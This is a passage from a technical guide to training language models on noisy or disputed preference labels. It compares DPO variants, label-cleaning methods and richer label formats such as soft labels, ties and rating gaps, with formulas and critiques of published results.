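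The most serious problem with these experiments is that each one uses a single judge or set of clean labels to define the right answer, so it counts every dissenting label as an error. In the necklace example, a simulation whose judge prefers the short answer would treat the labels from the 40% of readers who prefer the long one as noise. It would then give a perfect score to a policy that always writes the short answer, even though those readers like that answer less.

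*PLC-DPO* (2026) separates ambiguous pairs, whose labels carry little information, from mislabeled pairs. But its stress tests on two more datasets still use flipped labels, at rates of 20% and 30%.

A more realistic experiment could use a dataset with several judgements per pair, such as MultiPref, which has four. Researchers could train one policy on a single randomly chosen judgement per pair and another on the majority's choice, then ask people with different tastes to compare the two policies' outputs. This would show how much real disagreement harms the policy and which people it serves less well as a result, and researchers wouldn't have to decide in advance which labels are wrong.

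## Correcting the loss or cleaning the data

A team that distrusts its labels but can't pay for new ones can change the loss to reduce the harm from wrong labels, or remove suspect pairs before training. Both can help, but less dependably than the original papers suggest. The oldest corrections show little benefit in later comparisons, and plain DPO sometimes performs best on data without added noise. Most of these studies use DPO, but the same changes to the loss also work for the reward model in PPO.

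### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every hard label as having a probability ε of being wrong. For a pair with margin m, the loss is

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

This loss is a weighted average of the DPO losses for the recorded label and its reverse. Plain DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, but this one is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, at a margin of ln((1 − ε)/ε). With ε at 0.2, the target is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the margin exceeds the target, training reduces it.

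Smoothing therefore stops a model from pushing the margin toward infinity on a pair with only one label. It treats correct and flipped labels alike, so a flipped label gets the same target margin of 1.39 in the wrong direction. It also shrinks margins that flips have already shrunk. For example, flipping 20% of labels turns a 90% preference into 74% and cuts its margin to 1.05, and smoothing at ε = 0.2 then lowers the margin to 0.59.

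### Subtracting the expected effect of flips

Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO (rDPO) to remove this bias. Their loss subtracts some of the reversed label's loss, where cDPO adds it:

L = [(1 − ε) · L(recorded) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, the recorded label has a weight of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and its reverse has a weight of −0.33.

To see that flips cancel on average, let L₊ be the DPO loss for the correct label and L₋ the loss for the wrong one. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, so the average rDPO loss is

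{(1 − ε) · [(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋] + ε · [(1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊]} / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] · L₊ / (1 − 2ε) = L₊

The L₋ terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. In the example above, rDPO turns the recorded 74% back into 90% and recovers the original margin of 2.20.

The drawback of rDPO's correction is higher variance. The formula that Chowdhury and colleagues derive implies that flipped labels cause 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much variance in rDPO's loss as in plain DPO's. Flips raise the number of labels needed by the same factor.

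The cancellation also needs many labels on similar pairs. For a single label, the weight on the gradient is 1.33 − σ(m) at ε = 0.2. This never falls below 0.33, so the loss has no minimum, and every label, flipped or not, gets a larger weight than under plain DPO. A model that can memorise individual pairs will therefore overfit them more with rDPO, whereas cDPO limits the overfitting.

The formula also needs a value for ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing by cross-validation, comparing several values on held-out data. In effect, rDPO converts a recorded share q into (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If 10% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 90% is recorded as 82%. Setting ε to 0.1 recovers the 90%, but setting it to 0.3 gives 130%, which no finite margin can fit. Agreement between annotators is only a rough guide to the right value.

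### Losses that don't need the noise rate

A symmetric loss is one where the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse always add up to the same constant. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply such losses to DPO and call the method SymPO. One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = σ(−m), where the two losses add up to 1. With random flips, its average is

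(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(m) + ε

Label flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best policy is the same for any flip rate ε below one half, and training doesn't require knowing ε.

The sigmoid loss also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the policy. Its gradient weight is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is largest at a margin of zero and shrinks in both directions. At a margin of −3, plain DPO gives a label a weight of 0.95, while the sigmoid loss gives it 0.05.

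In exchange, the sigmoid loss discards the strength of the preference. For any majority above 50%, the average loss is lowest at an infinite margin, so 60% and 99% preferences have the same target. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the loss preserves the order of the rewards, and that the right order is enough to improve on the reference model, given unlimited data.

*ROPO* compromises by adding α times the sigmoid loss to the DPO loss and rescaling the sum. With α at 10, a pair's weight in the gradient is 0.99 at a margin of zero and 0.46 at a margin of −3, and it never falls below 0.33 however strongly the policy contradicts the label. Training alternates with a filtering step that discards a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest loss. For some of the discarded prompts, *ROPO* samples new responses from the policy.

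Filtering by DPO's own loss would work less well. If 30% of labels are flipped and true preferences are 60%, the paper's bound guarantees that a correct label has a lower loss than a flipped one only when the partly trained model's predicted probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values.

Distributionally robust methods minimise the loss for the worst dataset within a set distance of the real one. Dr. DPO applies this to the whole dataset, which gives each pair its own weight. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that guarding against changes in the prompts and responses is needlessly cautious, because developers control how those are collected. Its method, DPO-PRO, guards only against errors in the labels.

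DPO-PRO needs soft labels. If a share q of people prefer response A, the loss replaces q with

q − √(ρ · q(1 − q))

while the policy favours A, and adds the square root instead while the policy favours B. The parameter ρ sets the amount of caution. With q at 0.74 and ρ at 0.1, training aims for a share of 60%. With hard labels, q is 0 or 1, the square root is zero, and the method is identical to plain DPO.

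These losses treat weak preferences very differently. The table shows the margin a model would learn with each loss from unlimited labels if 20% were flipped at random. DPO-PRO uses the recorded shares as soft labels.

| Loss | True preference of 60% | True preference of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Margin without flips | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Plain DPO | 0.24 | 1.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
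| Sigmoid loss | Infinite | Infinite |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.41 |

If 60% of readers prefer the short necklace answer, the sigmoid loss pushes the policy to write only that answer, while DPO-PRO keeps the reference model's odds. A team that chooses between them by benchmark score is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether the policy will still write the answer that the other 40% prefer.

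### Estimating which labels are right

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be right. They use expectation–maximisation, a method that alternates between two steps. It calculates the probability that each label is right from the current policy and reliabilities, then uses those probabilities to update both. If the policy's margin implies a probability p for the recorded choice, and the annotator is right with probability η, the label is right with probability

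w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the annotator's reliability is 0.8 and the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.3. Then w is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. The loss weights the recorded label by 0.63 and the reversed label by 0.37. The annotator's new reliability is the average of w over all the annotator's labels. Cao and colleagues update this average gradually from batch to batch.

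The net push towards the recorded label is w − p, or 0.33 here, compared with 0.70 in plain DPO. If the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of only 1%, the push falls to 0.03. It doesn't change direction, because w is always larger than p as long as w is calculated from the current policy and the reliability is above 50%. Cao and colleagues write that training turns towards the opposite preference when the policy gives the recorded choice a low probability, but their formula doesn't support this.

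They also prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the policy's probabilities already match people's real preferences. Training is supposed to produce that match, so the proof offers limited reassurance. Their experiment is more useful. They flipped some labels in copies of a dataset, trained a small model, and found that the estimates closely followed the reliabilities they had created.

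*PLC-DPO*, from August 2026, allows for labels to be uninformative, as when two responses are equally good, as well as right or flipped. It measures how many running standard deviations each pair's margin is from the running average. Pairs well above the average count mostly as right, pairs well below it count mostly as flipped, and pairs near it get the most weight as ties. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a penalty on large margins in either direction. Training starts with ordinary DPO and introduces the correction gradually.

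Because the method compares each pair's margin with the average, it can treat a pair as flipped even when the policy agrees with its label. If margins average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a margin of 0.2 is positive but 1.6 standard deviations below average. The weights are also poor estimates of the noise rate. The method put 27% of its weight on "flipped" when 5% of labels were deliberately flipped, and 47% when 30% were. Mistakes already in the data may explain some of the excess.

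The third category seems useful. With 30% of the training pairs replaced by pairs of equally rated responses, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, while RE-PO won 51.6%. The evidence from real disagreement is weaker. On MultiPref, the average weight on "uninformative" was 0.08 for unanimous pairs and only 0.10 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

All these methods give each pair of responses a single weight. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual tokens instead, since a rejected response can contain correct steps and a preferred one can contain mistakes. But it compares tokens at the same position in the two responses, and the tenth token of one often has little to do with the tenth token of the other.

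### Results with and without added flips

Nishimori and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of losses. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, and GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. They gave rDPO the true rate of added label flips and used only ROPO's loss, without its filtering. The table shows win rates in percent.

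| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

cDPO and rDPO did no better than plain DPO, even with the correct ε. The sigmoid loss and ROPO's loss did better throughout, but much of their advantage has nothing to do with the added flips. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led plain DPO by 3.0 points with no flips and by 5.2 points with 40%. Wrong labels already in the data could explain the lead at 0%, or the loss may simply have suited the training settings. Nishimori and colleagues averaged over ten samples of responses from each trained model, so their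 significance tests don't cover differences between training runs.

Training made only one pass over the data, so there was also little memorisation for a robust loss to prevent. The gap between the losses was far wider in a toy task with pairs of handwritten digits and 100 passes. Flipping 20% of the labels in that task lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 73.9% with DPO's loss, but only from 91.2% to 85.6% with the sigmoid loss.

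Kim and colleagues found a case where plain DPO clearly won when no noise was added to the labels. They trained Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for scheduling health workers' calls in a maternal health programme, using labels from a language model. Plain DPO had a win rate of 55.0%, ahead of Dr. DPO at 40.0% and DPO-PRO at 35.3%. When 30% of the labels were flipped, the order reversed, with DPO-PRO at 63.9%, Dr. DPO at 54.8% and plain DPO at 45.0%. It is hard to see why worse labels would raise DPO-PRO's win rate by almost 29 points, so differences between runs probably account for part of the result.

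On UltraFeedback with 30% of the labels flipped, DPO-PRO scored below plain DPO on all three measures in the paper, although its text reports that DPO-PRO did better at every noise level on the two measures that use a reward model. DPO-PRO did beat plain DPO with 60% of the labels flipped, but at that rate most labels are wrong, so any method that learns less from them has an advantage.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO without adding noise. It raised DPO's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B. Label smoothing reached 29.7% and 41.3%, and rDPO 28.1% and 37.3%. But the seven-point gain with Mistral depends on a tuned setting. Every reliability started at 0.9, and the other three starting values they tried gave scores of about 31%.

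The gain also didn't appear in the largest comparison, in *PLC-DPO*, which covers 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The comparison used an open reward model to score each method against plain DPO trained on the same data, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Method | Average win rate against plain DPO | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.5% | 41.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.3% | 37.6% |
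| RE-PO | 49.2% | 36.5% |
| ROPO | 46.7% | 12.7% |

ROPO averaged 59.6% on UltraFeedback, close to PLC-DPO's 60.7%, but failed badly elsewhere, which lowered its overall average. A loss that the paper calls rDPO came second overall at 55.5%, but the paper credits it to Park and colleagues, so it may not be the loss described above. In a separate test on UltraFeedback without added flips, plain DPO beat cDPO in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. With the smallest model, plain DPO also beat PLC-DPO on two of seven benchmarks.

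*PLC-DPO* reports this comparison of its own method with the others, using one fixed recipe for all datasets, and the other methods might do better with tuning. Its test with added label flips used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and only 80 prompts, so each win rate could be off by about 11 points. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 62% of comparisons with a DPO model trained on the original labels and ROPO won 57%, while RE-PO fell to 39% and Dr. DPO to 34%.

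### Removing or reversing suspect pairs

Cleaning the dataset before training does not change the loss. Gao and colleagues' confidence filter needed a judge that already had the right answers. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) used four public datasets to test 13 methods that a team could use in practice. For the main comparison, they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores for nine of the methods. Scores can be compared only within a column.

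| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models reject the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label in the same cases | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only if all six reject the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if GPT-4o rejects the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
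| Reverse the label in the same cases | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove the smallest margins under reward models trained on the same data | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep the 6,000 most varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Remove responses that are too easy to predict or that the prompt doesn't help predict | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |

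Of the 13 methods, only removing pairs by majority vote raised the score on all four datasets. Reversing labels usually did worse than removing the pairs, and on SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 every method that reversed labels scored lower than no cleaning.

Yeh and Li read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs from HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many flagged pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Reversing the label can't repair such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were already correct. In most of the HH-RLHF pairs where GPT-4o and the vote disagreed, the two responses were similar in quality, and in some of these both were harmful. A single judge must pick one response, so it keeps about half of these pairs, while six models tend to split and remove more of them.

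Majority-vote removal also worked with other losses, raising the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of eight losses and four datasets. Its benefit depended more on the dataset. Across five base models, it helped in all ten cases on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Changing the loss did not replace cleaning in these experiments. On all four datasets, rDPO trained on the cleaned data scored lower than plain DPO trained on the original data.

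These scores come from a reward model, and reward models also did the cleaning. If the six voting models and the final judge share biases, the scores will overstate the benefit of cleaning. Yeh and Li partly address this by repeating the scoring with other reward models and by comparing GPT-4o's judgments with human judgments on 50 examples. They also report how often GPT-4o rated answers from the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as those from the model trained on uncleaned data. This counts ties as successes, so a figure above 50% doesn't show an improvement.

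It remains unclear why, on SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models reject halved the score, while removing those pairs and many others raised it by a third. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of a gain comes from training on less data. Without known correct labels, Yeh and Li couldn't measure how many bad labels each method caught or how many good ones it threw away.

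### Errors that point the same way

Most of these corrections rely on errors being random, so that the policy or reward model is right more often than the labels it contradicts. The hurried annotators in the earlier example have an overall noise rate of 30%, but on pairs where the shorter response is better, only 40% of their labels favour it. If a team correctly estimates ε as 0.3 and uses rDPO, the correction strengthens this error by lowering the effective share of labels favouring the shorter response from 40% to (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 2 × 0.3), or 25%.

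The sigmoid loss fails too, because 1 − 2ε is negative on those pairs, so the best policy for the noisy labels is the worst one for the true preferences. Filtering by loss also fails, because once the policy has learned that longer answers win, the correct labels on these pairs have the highest loss and the filter removes them first. A vote by outside reward models helps only if those models don't favour length themselves. *PLC-DPO* reports that its evidence is similarly unreliable when the policy and the reference model share the same errors.

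Nishimori and colleagues allow the annotators' error rate to depend on which response in a pair is better. They still assume that each error rate is below one half and doesn't otherwise depend on the pair. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) observe that earlier research on robust DPO mainly addresses random noise or shifts in the data, and they develop separate methods for labels that are flipped deliberately.

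### Minority views that look like noise

Expectation–maximisation has a similar weakness with sincere disagreement, because RE-PO assumes one true preference for each pair. Suppose an annotator likes detailed answers, but the policy has learned the majority's preference for short ones. If the policy gives the annotator's choice a probability of 90% on half of their pairs and 10% on the other half, their estimated reliability settles at 50%, where w equals p and their labels have no effect on training. If they disagree with the policy on more than half of the pairs, the estimate falls below 50% and their labels count as evidence for the opposite choice.

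Cao and colleagues trained on MultiPref and estimated a separate reliability for each of its 227 annotators. They found that most were reliable, but a sizeable group received lower weights. With Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. That benchmark uses a single language model as judge, so it can't show whether the lower-weighted annotators were careless or had different tastes.

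Huang, Zong and colleagues go further in the same direction in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, RGPO, estimates annotators' reliability, infers a "latent ground truth" label and prioritizes pairs with high consensus. They acknowledge that some tasks are subjective and that people have different standards. On such tasks, though, the high-consensus pairs are mostly those on which nobody holds a minority view, so training on them teaches the policy little about the pairs on which people disagree.

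Cleaning raises the same concern, because reward models are most likely to disagree on pairs that people would also disagree about. Before deleting flagged pairs, a team can check whether the pairs come disproportionately from particular annotators, topics or languages. If they do, the filter may be removing a point of view.

### Choosing a method

Plain DPO is the sensible starting point, since several corrections have failed to beat it. The next step is to read a few hundred pairs, some picked at random and some whose labels conflict with the scores of several reward models, and record what is wrong with them. This takes some staff time but avoids correcting for the wrong problem.

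| What the reading turns up | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Poor prompts, or two bad responses | Remove the pairs; reversing the labels won't help |
| Scattered mistakes on questions with a right answer | The sigmoid loss or ROPO's loss |
| A few careless annotators, with annotator names recorded | RE-PO, after checking who gets a low weight |
| Many pairs of equally good responses | PLC-DPO, or remove the pairs |
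| Several labels per pair that show weak preferences | Train on the shares; add DPO-PRO only if weak preferences should count for less |
| Mistakes that favour one feature, such as length | Correct the instructions and relabel a sample |
| Sincere differences in taste | Keep the pairs and decide whom the model is for |

cDPO is easy to add and worth a try when a model must pass over the same labels several times. rDPO is harder to recommend, because it needs a good estimate of ε and has rarely repaid the effort.

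Any correction should be compared with plain DPO on the full dataset, with at least three training runs of each. A cleaned dataset should be compared with a random subset of the same size as well. People should judge the outputs, including some whose tastes match the labels that were down-weighted. If the gain is smaller than the spread between runs, plain DPO is the better choice because it is simpler.

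## Comparison labels that record strength, ties and disagreement

The corrections in the previous section rely on guesses about which labels are doubtful, because a hard label records only the winner. Annotators usually know more than that, such as whether the two responses seemed equally good or one seemed much better. A team that asks several people to judge the same pair can also see how much they agree. Recording this information takes extra work from annotators, and using it usually requires changing the loss.

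The table counts the judgements needed for 1,000 preference pairs. Ordinary hard labels take 1,000.

| Format | What annotators do | Judgements | Noise it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | Four people each pick a winner | 4,000 | Single labels that hide a divided opinion |
| Tie option | Pick a winner or declare a tie | 1,000 | Arbitrary choices between near-equal responses |
| Strength | Pick a winner and say by how much | 1,000, each a little slower | Mistakes that fall mainly on close pairs |
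| Winner and ratings | Pick a winner and rate both responses | 3,000 | The same, with a finer measure of the gap |
| Preference over preferences | Pick winners, then say which of two pairs is clearer (two such checks per pair) | 3,000 | Rating scales that people use differently |
| Spread of scores | Four people each compare with strength, or rate | 4,000 or more | Contested pairs that look like agreed ones |

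None of these formats corrects a bias that all annotators share. If everyone favours longer answers out of habit, the labels will show a strong and unanimous preference for them.

### Training on the share of votes

Suppose three of four annotators prefer the short necklace answer. With q as the share of votes for it, the soft-label loss is

L = −q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m)

This is the label-smoothing loss with a measured share, q, in place of a fixed error rate. The gradient is weighted by q − σ(m), where m is the margin and σ(m) is the predicted probability. With q at 0.75, the weight reaches zero at a margin of ln 3 (about 1.10). Taking the majority vote instead would set q to 1, and training would push the margin up without limit. The same loss works for a reward model. It needs no new code, because training on the four votes as four separate hard labels gives the same average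 loss.

Four votes give a rough estimate of what people think, and when all four agree, the target margin is infinite again. Adding one imaginary vote to each side keeps the target finite. A 4–0 vote then becomes 5 out of 6, with a target margin of 1.61, and a 3–1 vote becomes 4 out of 6, with a target margin of 0.69.

A team with money for 10,000 judgements could label 10,000 different pairs once each instead of collecting repeated votes on fewer pairs. If the model generalises across similar pairs, single labels can teach it the same average preference over a wider range of prompts. Repeated votes are more useful when the model could memorise single labels over several training passes, or when the team needs to know which pairs people disagree on.

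*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), a paper on training classifiers with soft labels, argues that when annotators persistently disagree, the distribution of their labels estimates the true probabilities far better than any single label. The same is true of preference labels, although vote counts alone can't distinguish mistakes from real disagreement.

Public data with several judgements per pair is no longer rare. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from four datasets, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3.

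Language models can supply soft labels more cheaply. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get them from a model acting as judge: ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers, ask for a numerical score, or read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens for each choice. The Bradley–Terry formula can also convert a reward model's scores into soft labels. All of these methods measure one judge's uncertainty, so a judge that always picks the short necklace answer produces a label of 100%, even if 40% of readers prefer the long one.

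### Slowing down on divided votes

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) objects that the soft-label loss follows the votes too closely and leaves the policy short of the best response. Its alternative, GDPO, multiplies the margin by 2q − 1 inside the ordinary DPO loss:

L = −log σ((2q − 1) · m)

An evenly split pair then has no effect on training, and a unanimous pair has its full effect. The table shows the gradient weight for a three-to-one vote.

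| Margin | Majority vote | Soft label | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.09 |

GDPO never stops widening the margin, so training on a three-to-one vote moves toward the same final target as training on a unanimous one, only more slowly. This suits a team that wants the majority's answer and regards dissent as a sign of a close call, but not one that wants to keep the minority's answer available.

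The paper reports better responses than with hard labels on Reddit summaries, HH-RLHF and a planning dataset, and large gains over soft-label DPO where most labels were only moderately confident. However, the labels came from a language model, so the results provide little evidence about votes that split because people have different tastes.

The paper's case against the soft-label loss rests partly on a toy problem with 100 possible actions. The policy trained with that loss gave the highest probability to an action in a low-reward region that was common in the data. This happened because the reference model outweighed a modest preference, as described earlier, and a smaller β would also have reduced the effect.

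### Ties

Many developers discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, whose developers removed pairs of similar responses before running DPO. The paper instead uses ties by replacing the Bradley–Terry model with one that includes a tie as a third outcome.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that people can't perceive a difference below some threshold α:

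P(A wins) = σ(m − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−m − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

With α at ln 3, the value used in their experiments, equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4% and 25% are ties. Davidson's 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. If it is also set so that equally good responses tie half the time, a margin of 2 gives 53% wins for A, 7% for B and 39% ties.

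The Rao–Kupper version of DPO has one loss for each kind of label:

L(win) = −log σ(m − α)

L(tie) = −log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α) + constant

A win label raises the margin, as in ordinary DPO. A tie label moves the margin towards zero, whether it is positive or negative, which keeps the odds between the two responses close to the reference model's.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this on translation and on Reddit summaries. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model translated each sentence 32 ways, and an automatic quality measure scored the results. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation marked as the winner, made the results worse. DPO variants that model ties reached about the same quality as DPO on clear pairs alone, with a lower KL divergence from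 the reference model.

In Chen, Yang and colleagues' experiments, ties therefore helped control drift without raising peak quality. Training on ties also made the policy better at identifying pairs of similar quality. The table shows how often each policy's margins correctly classified new translation pairs under the Rao–Kupper model, with β at 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
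| DPO on clear pairs | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, with a winner marked for each tie | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, with ties marked as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

The policy trained only on clear pairs produced large margins even between nearly equal translations. Its margins on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version.

A 50% soft label, which Christiano and colleagues used for ties in 2017, also pulls the margin to zero. The main comparison doesn't include this simpler option, so it is unclear how much the three-outcome models add. The ties also came from automatic scores. When people choose "tie", they may mean that both responses are good, that both are useless or that they couldn't decide. Labelling instructions should at least separate being unable to decide from the other two. A 2–2 vote differs from all three, because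 all four annotators may have had firm preferences.

### Margins and weights for strength

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is the best-known early use of strength labels. Its annotators marked how much better the chosen response was, and the reward-model loss turned that into a required lead, k:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − k)

If the rewards differ by 0.8, ordinary training gives the pair a weight of 0.31. With a margin k of 2, the weight is 0.77, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin made Llama 2's helpfulness reward model more accurate, mostly on pairs whose responses were clearly different. HelpSteer2-Preference later tested a loss that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, and it did better than the margin.

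Weighting labels by strength reduces the effect of noise only if annotators make fewer mistakes on pairs where they report a strong preference. Suppose half of the labels say "slightly better" and 30% of those are wrong, while the other half say "much better" and 5% of those are wrong. In total, 17.5% of labels are wrong. If the "much better" labels count three times as much, wrong labels make up about 11% of the total weight. If misclicks are equally common in both groups, weighting doesn't change their share of the total weight.

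### Adding rating gaps to DPO

Ratings measure the strength of a preference more finely than two or three categories do. The gap between two ratings can be converted into a soft label. With the logistic function, ratings of 4 and 3 give a target of 73%, and ratings of 5 and 1 give 98%. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that two existing methods, RPO and Distilled DPO, effectively do this. RPO uses the labels in the soft-label loss, while Distilled DPO uses a squared error.

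Viano and colleagues combine the rating gap with the recorded winner. Let g be the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. Their three losses are

RDPO: L = −log σ(m − (β/β₁) · g)

RIPO: L = (m − (β/β₁) · g − 1/2)²

ML-RDPO: L = −log σ(m) + (g − m)² / (2V)

RDPO comes from adding the rating to the reward in the objective that PPO and DPO share. The best policy then multiplies the reference model's probability by exp(r/β + rating/β₁), so part of the DPO margin is due to the ratings. RDPO subtracts that part and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the rest. RIPO does the same with IPO's squared loss.

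A larger β₁ means less trust in the ratings. With β at 0.1 and a rating gap of 2, RDPO requires a lead of 2 when β₁ is 1/10 and a lead of 8 when β₁ is 1/40. As β₁ grows, the lead shrinks towards zero and RDPO approaches plain DPO. The right β₁ depends on the rating scale, since doubling every rating has the same effect as halving β₁.

ML-RDPO treats the rating gap as a measurement of the true margin, with a normally distributed error of variance V. When V is small, the ratings are treated as precise and the margin stays close to the gap. For a gap of 2, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.00 when V is 0.01 and at 2.66 when V is 10. ML-RDPO therefore has a finite target even with a hard label, unlike RDPO. It can also train on data where only some pairs have ratings, whereas RDPO needs a gap for every pair.

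Ratings can help because comparisons measure large gaps poorly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is 5 points better wins 99.3% of the time and one that is 10 points better wins 99.995%, so telling them apart takes many labels. In Viano and colleagues' guarantees, the amount of data DPO needs grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. ML-RDPO avoids this if the ratings are accurate enough. RDPO's guarantee is no worse than DPO's, apart from constants, but only if β₁ matches the accuracy of the ratings, and a team rarely knows that accuracy.

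### Results with good and bad ratings

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO was best in two and RPO in one.

Zephyr-7B's score on AlpacaEval depended a lot on the two trust settings. The starting model scored 15.1%, and each score has a standard error of up to 1.5 points.

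| RDPO, β₁ | Win rate | ML-RDPO, V | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

These win rates were presumably measured against GPT-4. The paper says the opponent was the starting model, but a model should score about 50% against itself. Low trust should bring both methods closer to plain DPO, yet it produced the worst scores, below the starting model. DPO may have worked badly with these training settings, which would make it an easy baseline to beat. The researchers also chose β₁ and V on AlpacaEval, one of the two benchmarks in the main comparison, and left DPO at its usual settings. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best β₁ was 1/200, so the setting doesn't carry over between model sizes.

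When the two scores were swapped in 10% or 30% of pairs to test the effect of bad ratings, RDPO with a β₁ of 1/40 got worse quickly, while RDPO with a β₁ of 1/10 was almost unaffected. Adding random noise to the ratings gave a similar pattern. In another test, ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half the pairs had no ratings.

These tests corrupted only the ratings and left the recorded winners unchanged. An annotator who misreads a response will probably get both the rating and the winner wrong, and RDPO then trains the model to give the wrong response a larger lead. ML-RDPO assumes that errors in the two labels are independent, but UltraFeedback derives its winners from the same scores, so the experiments don't test that assumption. A team could make independence more plausible by having different people rate and compare the responses.

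### Asking which of two pairs is clearer

Ratings bring back the problem of people using a scale differently. Chittepu and colleagues avoid it by extending comparison one level up. A labeller sees two preference pairs, possibly with different prompts, and says in which one the winner is further ahead. If that is the pair with margin m_s, and the other has margin m_w, the loss is

L = −log σ(m_s − m_w)

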